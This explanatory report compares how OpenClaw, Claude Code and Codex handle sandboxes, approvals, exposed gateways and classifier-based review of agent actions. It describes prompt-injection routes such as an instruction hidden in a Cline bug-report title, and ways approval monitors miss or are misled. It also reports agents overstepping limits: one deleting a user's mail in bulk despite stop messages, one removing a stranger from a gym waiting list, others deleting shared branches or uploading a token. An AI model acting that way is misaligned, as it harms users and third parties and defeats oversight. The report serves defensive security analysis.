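# Security practices in open-source agent frameworks and in commercial AI agents

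## What are open-source agent frameworks and lab-deployed agents?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files or send messages. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it context, carries out its tool calls and enforces any limits. An open-source agent framework provides a harness whose code is public and which users install and run themselves. The best known is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project in November 2025. A lab-deployed agent is a product that an AI company ships and supports, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

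Makers of open-source agent frameworks and of lab-deployed agents both have to decide what an agent may do by default, who approves its actions, how outsiders report flaws and how the maker fixes them, and what happens after an incident. The two kinds can be compared on these four decisions.

### How an agent handles an email

Suppose a man's brother asks him which iPad he bought for their father. The answer sits in a receipt somewhere in his email, so he tells his agent to find it and send it on. (OpenClaw used this errand as an example when it announced version 2.0.)

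In OpenClaw, the request first reaches the gateway, a central process that runs all the time, connects chat apps to the agent and holds the credentials. The harness builds a prompt from the request, a list of available tools and a set of memory files. *Agents Unleashed*, an explainer from early 2026, lists default files that cover the user, the agent's identity, the rules for its behaviour, its tools, and when it should connect to which application. Both the user and the agent can edit these files. The harness then sends the prompt to a model, which usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

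The model returns a structured request to run the mail-search tool with certain words. The harness checks the request against the current rules and runs the tool, which logs in to the mail service with a token the user stored during set-up. The mail service treats this as an ordinary login by the account's owner. The tool returns the receipt as text, and the harness adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model then calls the messaging tool with the brother's address and the name of the iPad. The loop continues until the model returns text without a tool call.

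The model can act on the mailbox only through the harness, so any firm limit has to be enforced in the harness or in the operating system below it. The model also receives the owner's request, the rules from the memory file and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which words are instructions.

### Where harm can enter

That last weakness makes prompt injection possible, where someone plants text in a web page, email or file and the agent takes it for an instruction. An attacker can reach the receipt-finding agent with just its owner's email address. The programmer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside (Krebs on Security, 2026). An agent that reads mail and sends messages has all three. In OpenClaw's naming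 announcement of January 2026, Steinberger called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry.

The hostile text can be very short. Krebs on Security reports that in January 2026 an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report to Cline, an AI coding assistant whose makers used a Claude session to sort such reports. Combined with several other flaws, this led to an official Cline update that installed OpenClaw on thousands of machines whose owners hadn't asked for it.

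A model's mistakes can do damage even without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to compact the conversation, shortening it to fit what the model can take in at once, and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting mail in bulk and kept going despite her messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer hosting it (her account is preserved in Willison 2026). Her instruction had existed only as text in the model's context, and the harness did not enforce it.

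In August, an OpenClaw agent harmed a third party by removing another customer from a gym class waiting list to move its owner up. The owner, a man in Australia, had asked it to book him into the class, and the agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a place. According to TechSpot, the agent removed the other customer unprompted.

Bugs in the harness are the most conventional danger. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, reported fifteen of them in mid-February 2026. His company sells automated flaw-finding and had reason to advertise the number, but OpenClaw had published advisories for all fifteen. The worst was in an extension that lets people phone the agent. An anonymous caller could get past the list of permitted callers and reach the agent and its tools. Most of the others also let the wrong person pass a check on who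 may command the agent. Such flaws can harm the owner even when the model follows every instruction correctly, because the instructions come from someone else.

The remaining way for an attacker to get in is through an add-on. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, consist of written instructions and often code, and users download many of them from ClawHub, a public registry. The victim of a malicious skill has agreed to install it. Goldman (2026) explained in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that a skill also differs from an ordinary app because the agent chooses when to use it and how to combine it with others, so a small mistake in permissions can become a serious one.

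### Limits, flaws and scores

Makers have two main ways to contain these risks. A sandbox is an isolated environment, enforced by the operating system or a container, that limits which files and networks a program can reach. An approval is a check by a person or another model before the agent carries out an action. A sandbox could keep a hijacked receipt-finding agent away from the tax returns on the same disk, but it would not stop the agent from forwarding the receipts, because its job requires reading and sending mail. An approval step could stop the forwarding if the reviewer checks the request carefully.

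A failure counts as a vulnerability only if it lets someone cross the project's trust boundary, the line that the project promises to defend. In OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger explains that the design assumes one trusted person per agent, so anyone who shares an agent with people they distrust has given those people its tools. The "wonderfully dumb" reports he receives include complaints that the agent runs commands. In most software, a stranger's ability to run commands would be one of the most serious flaws. An agent is meant to run commands, so the flaw is in letting the wrong people ask it to.

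A security advisory is a notice describing a flaw, posted on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. It starts out private and is later either published or closed. Many published flaws also receive a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Severity is usually measured with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score rises if an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs no account and no action by the victim, and can read, alter or destroy a great deal. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and those of 9.0 and above are critical. The telephone flaw met all these conditions and scored 9.4, which is critical.

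However, a CVSS score rates the severity of a flaw and doesn't measure how many people it harmed. A flaw rated 9.4 may harm nobody if few people enable the extension that contains it. The deletion of Yue's mail has no CVSS score because nobody crossed a security boundary.

### OpenClaw's growth and ownership

Steinberger made the project's first commit, or saved change, on 24 November 2025, when it was called Warelay and relayed WhatsApp messages. Willison traced its later names through the code's history: CLAWDIS in early December, Clawdbot in January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. Clawdbot became Moltbot after Anthropic's lawyers objected to the pun on "Claude". Steinberger wrote that he replaced Moltbot because it "never quite rolled off the tongue".

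The project grew over the same weeks, from more than 100,000 GitHub stars when it took its final name to 196,000 by mid-February, when 600 people had contributed code. Less than four months after the first commit, it passed 250,000 stars and overtook React, a widely used library for building web pages, according to Tianzhou's *OpenClaw Surpasses React to Become the Most-Starred Software Project on GitHub*. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (copies that others can modify) by 26 August. A star is a bookmark, so these figures measure attention better than use.

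In February Steinberger announced on steipete.me that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised continued support for the project. For a time volunteers kept running the project after companies had begun to rely on it, and *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) described the strain. The foundation opened in July as an American non-profit with the project's first full-time staff. OpenClaw's announcement names the University of Michigan as the largest donor and OpenAI as another major one. The code keeps its MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. Steinberger, now employed by OpenAI, still makes the technical decisions. The announcement cites OpenAI's commitment to keep the project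 open and independent but does not give the terms.

Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026, with 933 contributors and more than 16,000 merged changes, about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. It added shared sessions, in which several people can work with one agent. These fit poorly with a design that assumes one trusted person per agent. The sandbox remained off by default. In *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, Franzen (2026) saw a personal tool turning into one for teams, and noted that public interest had fallen well below its March peak.

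### The other frameworks and the commercial agents

Several other open-source projects face the same problems. Hermes Agent is a self-hosted assistant that Reddit users now often recommend to newcomers instead of OpenClaw, according to TechSpot. Paperclip coordinates teams of agents working on a user's goals. LangChain is a library programmers use to build agents, and Langflow lets people build them by connecting blocks on screen.

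Claude Code and Codex both began as programming tools in the first half of 2025. Each reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands, either on the user's computer or on the company's servers. Both companies have since moved closer to what OpenClaw offers. Within two days in February 2026, Anthropic let users control a Claude Code session on their computer from a phone and added recurring scheduled tasks to Cowork, its agent for general office work. Willison pointed out that phone control and scheduled tasks were two of the main attractions of OpenClaw and its imitators.

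### Why the divide is not clean

Open-source projects and companies use each other's work. The command-line version of Codex is open source. OpenAI gives OpenClaw free use of its models and supplies it with Codex Security, a tool that searches code for flaws. It also employs Steinberger as head of an internal team called Claw Labs. OpenClaw can run Codex as its harness, and users who choose this for OpenAI's models have installed a community project but rely on a company's safeguards, including Guardian, which checks actions one at a time. Microsoft built a commercial agent, Scout, on OpenClaw's code.

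"Open-source" and "commercial" are loose labels for three separate variables: whether the code is open, whether a hobbyist or a company pays for the work, and whether the user or a vendor runs the harness.

| Agent | Code | Who pays for the work | Who runs the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, November 2025 | open | one programmer, in his spare time | the user |
| OpenClaw, since July 2026 | open | a foundation with staff and corporate donors | the user |
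| KiloClaw | OpenClaw's open code | the company Kilo, on top of the foundation | Kilo |
| Codex, command line | open | OpenAI | the user |
| Claude Code, command line | closed | Anthropic | the user |
| Claude Code, web | closed | Anthropic | Anthropic |

KiloClaw is the hosted version of OpenClaw that Kilo's *OpenClaw founder to OpenAI...now what?* describes.

Open code lets outsiders look for flaws, so more flaws become public and, if someone fixes them, fewer remain. Funding determines how many people are available to respond to reports of flaws.

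Whoever hosts an agent applies its updates and can misconfigure it. Krebs on Security reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, and that a misconfigured one could give an outsider every credential the agent used. A hosting company can prevent such errors by individual owners, but one error of its own could affect all its customers. Genspark, another vendor, gives each user of its OpenClaw version a separate virtual computer in Microsoft's cloud so that malware lands there and not on the user's laptop, The Information reported. This does less to protect the user's mailbox, because a token stored in the cloud still gives access to it. Even if the user runs the harness at home, the text of the email it reads still goes to a model provider unless the model also runs locally.

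If OpenClaw's public record shows more flaws than Claude Code's, the cause could be its visible code, its small early staff or the way its users run it. The closest comparisons are between agents that differ in only one of these three factors. For example, the command-line versions of Codex and Claude Code are both funded by a company and run by the user, but only Codex's code is open. Another close comparison is between OpenClaw before and after it could pay people.

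## What can each agent reach before anyone changes a setting?

The command-line version of Codex runs every command in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Claude Code's command-line version also has a sandbox, but it is optional on the user's own machine. OpenClaw has one that is off by default. Codex, which is open source, therefore has the strictest sandbox default of the three, and Claude Code shows that commercial backing does not guarantee that a sandbox is on by default.

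The table compares fresh installs, using the settings that OpenClaw and Anthropic document for their agents and that OpenAI documents for Codex in *Agent approvals & security*.

| Agent and date of documentation | Sandbox | Files that commands can change | Network | Who can instruct it | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, September–October 2026 | off | anything the owner's account can change | open | users of the local machine and approved chat contacts; container images listen openly | files in the owner's home directory |
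| Codex on the user's machine, May 2026 | on | the current folder and temporary folders | off | the user | on the user's machine |
| Codex in OpenAI's cloud, May 2026 | isolated container | files in the container | off once the agent starts | the user | OpenAI removes secrets before the agent starts |
| Claude Code on the user's machine, August 2026 | optional | in Manual mode, the starting folder; elsewhere with permission | in Manual mode, mostly with permission | the user | macOS Keychain, or files with restricted access |
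| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud, August 2026 | separate virtual machine for each session | files in the virtual machine | limited | the user | the GitHub token stays outside the virtual machine |

### Codex and Claude Code

When the model behind Codex requests a command, the harness runs it under operating-system restrictions, using Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. These block any write outside the permitted folders and any network connection. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the same limits apply to anything the command starts, such as a package manager or a test runner. Hostile text in a file can change which commands the model requests, but it cannot remove these limits. Even inside the project, Codex cannot write to the folders that hold the version history and the agent's own settings, where a malicious change could outlast the session.

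These defaults limit writing and network access, but restricting reads requires a separate setting, so a hijacked Codex session might still read a private key elsewhere on the disk. The command that read the key could not send it anywhere, though, because the sandbox blocks external communication, one part of the "lethal trifecta". Codex can still search the web, but by default it searches an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which gives an attacker fewer chances to plant instructions.

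The protection also depends on the machine. On Linux, OpenAI asks users to install bubblewrap first. Without it, Codex uses a bundled helper that some distributions block, and warns the user at startup if the helper can't work. The sandbox may also fail inside a Docker container. In that case, OpenAI advises users to rely on the container for isolation and turn off Codex's own sandbox, but warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

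On a user's machine, Claude Code relies first on rules in its harness. In Manual mode, it can write only to the folder where the user started it, and it asks before it changes files, runs commands that could alter the system or fetches anything from the web. The starting mode depends on the user's plan and settings. An optional sandbox adds file and network limits around shell commands. Without the sandbox, the boundary holds only if the harness classifies each command correctly and someone answers the prompts carefully. Reading is less restricted here too. Simple read-only commands run without a prompt and can read more of the disk than Claude Code's own file tools can, and the rules that would block them apply only when the sandbox is on.

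Anthropic's cloud version automatically runs each session in its own virtual machine, which Anthropic reclaims after a period of inactivity. The real GitHub token stays outside that machine. The agent holds a narrower credential, which an outside proxy exchanges for the real token when the agent needs to reach GitHub. Malware in the session would find only the narrower credential, and the agent can push code only to the branch it is working on. In OpenAI's cloud, a set-up phase can use the network and secrets to install what the project needs, and OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent's phase begins.

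Users can easily mistake Claude Code's Remote Control for the cloud version. It lets a person direct the agent from a browser or phone, but the agent runs on that person's own computer under the local default settings, with no virtual machine or added sandbox.

### What OpenClaw leaves open and what it closes

By default, OpenClaw runs commands without approval prompts on the gateway host, the same machine that holds the credentials. The commands can read and change whatever the owner's account can. According to Techzine, that includes a folder of API keys, login tokens and service passwords, and often SSH keys, browser profiles and password manager databases. It also includes the agent's own notes. In one compromised installation that VentureBeat described, everything the owner had told the assistant was in unencrypted text files. Claude Code on Linux and Windows also keeps its tokens in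 files that only the user's account can open. Those permissions keep out other people who use the computer, but not commands that the agent runs as the user.

By default, OpenClaw protects the agent by limiting who can reach it. The gateway listens only on loopback, so only programs on the same computer can connect, and it does not listen more widely unless authentication works. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, a stranger who messages the agent on most chat apps gets a pairing code, and the agent does not process the message. Group chats work only if the owner has listed them, and usually only when someone mentions the agent by name. The two documented exceptions are container images, the ready-made packages for running OpenClaw in Docker, which listen beyond loopback by default, and a few workplace chat channels, which treat every member of the workspace as trusted.

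Once someone gains access, few internal controls limit what they can reach. An agent with the messaging tool can send messages to other conversations and chat services, so a request that arrives on Telegram can result in a message on Discord. Any agent outside a sandbox can also read the transcripts of every other agent on the same gateway, including other users' transcripts.

When the optional sandbox uses Docker, OpenClaw runs the agent's tools in a container with no network, a read-only system disk and none of Linux's special privileges. While the sandbox is active, the agent cannot request that a command run on the host. If a command specifies the sandbox and none exists, the command fails instead of running on the host. Owners can share folders with the container, but OpenClaw checks each path before and after following any links, and it blocks credential and system folders with a list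 that nobody can switch off. OpenClaw's *Docker backend* guide describes another setting that makes the agent's workspace read-only.

With the sandbox on, OpenClaw restricts network access as strictly as Codex does, and probably restricts file reading more strictly, because the container holds only what the owner shares. The gateway, which holds the credentials and chat connections, stays outside the container, so a hostile script that the agent runs cannot search the disk for passwords.

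OpenClaw can also send coding work to a throwaway cloud machine. The machine's temporary credentials last ten minutes, and it holds no lasting key to GitHub or a model provider. This is close to Anthropic's design for cloud sessions, but the owner has to set up OpenClaw's version. Hermes Agent users can similarly configure a separate backend for commands, file work and Python code.

### One trusted owner, one machine

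The argument for OpenClaw's defaults is that a personal assistant needs wider access than a coding agent. A coding agent works in one folder, so its maker can block access to the rest of the computer without losing much functionality. A personal assistant may be asked to find a receipt in the mail, rename photos or restart a media server, and it could not do many of these tasks in a container without network access or the owner's files. If the machine belongs to the owner and only the owner can give orders, a command that runs without an approval prompt does not deprive anyone else of anything. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* accordingly calls unprompted commands on the host an intentional choice and not a vulnerability in itself.

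OpenClaw also has some reason to rank identity (who can talk to the agent) first among its defences, scope (where it can act) second and the model last. Most failures, by its account, are simple cases in which someone messaged the agent and it did what they asked. Pairing codes and a gateway that listens only locally address that failure directly.

They do nothing about text the agent reads while doing tasks for the owner, such as a stranger's email. OpenClaw's third principle, which is to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage, covers this case. The sandbox is the main tool for limiting damage, but it is off by default. The defaults therefore implement the first principle much more fully than the third.

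Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, saw a general trade-off behind such choices. None of the eight agent platforms they classified combined running on the user's machine with enterprise-grade security. ZeroClaw, a lighter open-source agent, takes a middle course. Its automatic setting picks the best sandbox the operating system offers at startup, but if it finds none, the agent runs without one. The sandbox lets the agent write to its workspace and the temporary folder and read little beyond those and some system folders. These read limits help guard against data theft, while outgoing connections stay open so that an assistant can still run errands. Codex instead blocks network access and restricts reading less.

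The other half of the assumption, one machine in the owner's hands, failed when users first rushed to install OpenClaw. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security firm Bitsight, described how people installed the agent in January and February 2026. Many wanted an assistant they could reach from anywhere, so they rented a cheap cloud server and put the control panel on the open internet. During set-up, users chose whether the gateway would listen on the local machine, all networks or a private network. Those who chose all networks got an insecure-connection error, and some then turned off the check that had blocked them. Others put a relay in front of the gateway, which made every visitor look like a local user and could leave the panel without any login.

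OpenClaw required a password or token from remote visitors, but at the time it accepted one as short as a single letter. Versions released before the last name change could run with no authentication, and Cruz's scans showed growing numbers of people installing them after the rename. The installer displayed clear warnings, but Cruz thought most users clicked through them. Steinberger had also written that "most non-techies should not install this".

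A gateway that listened only on the local machine was not fully protected either. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes an early flaw, since fixed, that let a malicious web page take over such a gateway by connecting through the owner's browser. Still, the defaults were meant to prevent exposure to the internet, and many people overrode them. In *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of users' security reports about OpenClaw, the largest category was access problems, including exposed gateways and permissive defaults.

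### How many gateways were exposed?

Four figures have circulated for the number of OpenClaw instances on the internet: about 21,000, 135,000, 245,000 and 500,000. They come from different methods, and the 500,000 figure is older than the 245,000 one, so together they don't show a steep rise.

The lowest count comes from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Censys, which scans the whole internet, searched for web pages with the title of the agent's control panel and found 21,639 on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. A stranger could reach these panels, but most still asked for a token before letting anyone in.

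The figure of 135,000 exposed OpenClaw instances comes from SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates companies' security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported the firm's first count as 40,214 instances on 28,663 internet addresses. Counting addresses instead would have cut the total by more than a quarter. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* links to a dashboard that updates every fifteen minutes, and the number kept growing. Penligent, another security vendor, traced the 135,000 to The Register, which gave it as the total at the time of writing. A later article put the dashboard's total above 220,000. Both figures count only the instances that SecurityScorecard could reach at the time.

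SecurityScorecard also estimated that 35.4% of deployments were exploitable through remote code execution, a type of flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the machine. VentureBeat's summary gives 15,200 such instances, which implies a base of about 43,000. Both numbers therefore describe the early scan, and the percentage shouldn't be applied to the later totals without a new measurement. Infosecurity Magazine's figure of 63% "vulnerable" must rest on a broader definition.

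The figure of half a million has the weakest basis. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks looked up OpenClaw on Censys during an interview with VentureBeat on 24 March and read out "almost half a million", against 230,000 a week before. The article does not give his query, so his search cannot be repeated. One week later CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) searched the same service, published the query and found 63,070, about an eighth as many. That search covered four ports (numbered entry points on a machine) and only instances that Censys had scanned since 30 March. It would miss gateways that answered elsewhere, such as those behind a relay.

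In May, Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026), a report on four OpenClaw flaws, including some in an optional sandbox, reported about 65,000 servers found by the search engine Shodan and about 180,000 found by another, ZoomEye. The figure of 245,000 is the sum of the two, and it counts many servers twice because both engines scan the same internet. The most recent figure, more than 54,000 exposed control panels, is based on Censys data and comes from ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (2026), an automated summary of an Axios story of 13 October.

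| Reported figure | Date in 2026 | Origin | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 21,000 | 31 January | Censys, 21,639 | reachable control panels, most of which asked for a token |
| 135,000 | February | SecurityScorecard's live dashboard | reachable instances at one moment in a growing count |
| 500,000 | 24 March | Maor's lookup, in VentureBeat | internet-facing instances, by an unpublished query |
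| 63,070 | 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys | reachable instances on four ports, by a published query |
| 245,000 | May | sum of two counts in Cyera | reachable servers, many probably counted twice |
| over 54,000 | October | Censys data, in ClawBeat | exposed control panels |

The best-documented totals since March range from about 50,000 to 65,000 instances reachable from the public internet. None of the totals is a count of misconfigured or exploitable gateways. Weak passwords are especially hard to count, because a researcher would have to try logging in to other people's machines. The share of owners who kept the default settings can't be calculated from these totals either, because scans miss gateways that accept connections only from their own machine, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

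CyberDesserts interpreted the fall in the count from 135,000 to 63,070 as a sign that owners had reacted to the warnings. Some surely had, but the two counts came from different firms using different methods. CyberDesserts also pointed out that when an owner closes the port, the instance drops out of the count but the agent keeps all its permissions. About half of the instances it found were on servers of three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Scans favour rented servers because home computers are usually hidden behind a router, but tens of thousands of agents were still running on rented servers rather than on their owners' own computers.

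Attackers also look for OpenClaw instances. Cruz relayed an account from researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and saw the first probes within minutes. According to CyberDesserts, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 addresses scanning that port on 31 March and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software uses the same port, so not all of the scans were aimed at OpenClaw.

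### What version 2.0 changed

Version 2.0's main change in this area was tighter handling of credentials. TechSpot reported that OpenClaw now masks the request when the agent needs a password, so the secret never enters the chat history or the text sent to the model. Owners can also connect the password manager 1Password to supply secrets. Without these changes, a password typed into a chat would stay in transcripts that other agents on the gateway can read and would be sent to the model provider with every request.

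The release also added workspace-only file access, a display of each plugin's origin before installation, and approvals that expire when an automation changes its behaviour. The file restriction helps prevent a model from opening the wrong document. It is weaker than a sandbox because a shell command run directly on the host can open any file that the owner's account can.

The sandbox stayed off by default, and its restrictions are the same as those in OpenClaw's July guide, which predates the release. OpenClaw describes a stricter set-up for companies, which an administrator has to configure. One command then shows where the agent's commands will run, and another audits the installation and flags settings that have drifted.

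OpenClaw did change its description of the owner. In May its security guide described a single-user personal assistant with one trusted operator per gateway. The current trust model allows "a single operator or a mutually trusting team", which suits the shared sessions of version 2.0. Administrators can give colleagues different roles, but OpenClaw describes these as guardrails for collaboration, not isolation between users. Transcripts remain visible across the gateway unless someone narrows the setting. OpenClaw advises people who do not trust one another to run separate gateways, preferably on separate machines or at least under separate accounts. A team that installs version 2.0 and keeps the default settings gives every member the trust that the original design reserved for one person.

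## Who approves an agent's actions, and how well does the check work?

An agent's harness can require approval from the user or a second model before running a command, or it can run the command without approval. By default, Codex requires the user's approval for actions that would go beyond its sandbox. Claude Code also used to require the user's approval, but since August 2026 a growing share of its sessions have started in a mode where a second model decides. OpenClaw runs commands without approval unless the owner changes a setting. In Anthropic's tests of its own product, the second model caught far more dangerous commands than people did, but it still let some through.

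### The decision path in each product

Claude Code groups its rules into permission modes, and users can switch between them during a session. Manual mode prompts before most changes. The acceptEdits mode lets the agent change files in the working folder without asking, which suits people who prefer to review all the changes at the end. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user accepts it. The dontAsk mode is for unattended automated jobs and refuses any action that would otherwise need a prompt. The bypassPermissions mode drops nearly all checks. In auto mode, a second model decides whether to allow an action.

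Users can add rules that always allow, ask about or deny a particular command. Deny rules hold in every mode, even bypassPermissions. According to Anthropic, the settings files inside a project can't start a session in auto mode or bypassPermissions, so opening a stranger's project doesn't by itself switch off the prompts.

Codex has a sandbox mode, which limits what commands can technically do, and a separate approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask, as OpenAI explains. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex works without interruption inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go outside it. Under "never", it doesn't ask, but the sandbox stays on unless the user removes that too. OpenAI calls the combination of no prompts and no sandbox Full Access. A stricter policy, "untrusted", prompted for every command that changed anything, even if the sandbox would have contained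 it. OpenAI retired this policy in August 2026, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026).

When Codex asks for approval, the user answers by default. Since April 2026, users can instead send these requests to auto-review, where a separate agent decides. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users must enable auto-review in the settings before it appears in the menu, and they must still select it there.

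OpenClaw's command policy has one setting for which commands may run and another for whether to ask first. These default to "full" and "off", so commands run without a prompt. A pairing code approves a person once, not each of their later requests. Owners can change these settings to allow only listed commands and approve exceptions themselves, or to refuse all commands.

OpenClaw describes approvals as guardrails for the owner's intentions and recommends sandboxing for strong boundaries. An approval covers the exact request and the local files that the command names, as far as OpenClaw can identify them. It does not cover everything a program may load once it starts, so someone who approves a script has not necessarily approved all the code that will run.

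| Product and setting | What runs without a check | Who decides the rest | Default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | reading and simple read-only commands | the user | until August 2026, and still in some sessions |
| Claude Code, auto | reading, and edits in the working folder | a second model | yes, in most interactive sessions |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | nearly everything | nobody | no |
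| Codex, on-request | whatever the sandbox permits | the user | yes |
| Codex, auto-review | whatever the sandbox permits | a reviewer agent | no |
| Codex, Full Access | everything | nobody | no |
| OpenClaw, as installed | every command | nobody | yes |
| OpenClaw, with a command list and prompts | commands on the list | the owner | no |

### Auto mode step by step

On 25 March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explained the design with cases from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. No attacker was involved in these cases. The agents were overeager, meaning they pursued the user's goal with steps the user had not authorised. Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly to catch such behaviour and honest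 mistakes.

When the agent requests an action in auto mode, the harness first checks the built-in allowances and the user's rules. It allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files. It ignores allow rules broad enough to permit anything. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" would let the agent run any program it could write.

Next, the harness allows edits to files inside the project, because users can inspect and undo them through version control. But edits to protected paths need a further check.

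Everything else goes to the classifier, a model used only to decide whether an action may run. It handles shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it would block, a second stage reviews the same material, reasoning in writing before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower second one.

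In Anthropic's original design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations because they might mislead the classifier, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removed the results of tool calls because hostile text usually enters through them. If a file tells the agent to post its passwords to a web address "for validation", the classifier receives the resulting command but not the file. It should block a command that sends passwords to an outside address, whatever prompted it.

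The classifier doesn't receive the agent's messages or tool results, so if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic tried including both, but the classifier then did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. The current version also receives the project's standing instructions to the agent and leaves out simple lookups.

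If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier also checks the tasks that the agent delegates to subagents (helper agents it starts) and the results they return. A separate probe scans web pages, files and command output before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like prompt injection.

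Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions. However, Anthropic warns that such a limit can disappear when the harness compacts the conversation, as happened with Summer Yue's instruction to her OpenClaw agent. A deny rule avoids this problem because it is stored in the settings rather than in the conversation.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that its reviewer gets the exact request and a compact transcript, which typically includes tool outputs and the agent's visible messages but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks. It can therefore find out where a job number came from, but hostile text in a file can also reach it. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. After a denial, the user can approve one retry of that exact action,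 but the reviewer may still refuse it.

### Tests of the second model

In its March article, Anthropic reported results from testing the classifier on three sets of actions. The first set was 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' use of Claude Code, which showed how often the classifier would block harmless work. The first stage alone blocked 850 calls (8.5%). After the second stage, 40 (0.4%) were blocked.

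The second set contained 52 real overeager actions that Anthropic had collected from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The full pipeline let through 17%, or about 9 of the 52. The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6%, or about 3. The second stage removed 810 of the 850 false alarms but let through about five more dangerous actions in the small set. The third set contained 1,000 invented attempts to send private data out. The first stage missed 18 of them, and the full pipeline missed 57.

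With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to shared code, and the agent might overwrite the change's history on the server, which the user had not asked for.

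Under Anthropic's current rules, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite. The approval normally covers one action. Anthropic has not said how much these rules reduced the 17% figure.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

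On invented test cases, OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the tests also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. These results don't show whether the reviewer is better or worse than Anthropic's classifier, because Anthropic's 52 overeager cases came from real sessions. OpenAI's own testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

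### How carefully do people check?

The classifier's 17% miss rate is best judged against the performance of the person it replaces. In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, approved 97.1% of requests in a sample week.

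Companies attribute these rates to approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop reading them. The rates alone do not prove this, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99%. Other user behaviour is stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many also avoided prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, often broadly enough to allow practically anything. At Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started with approvals off.

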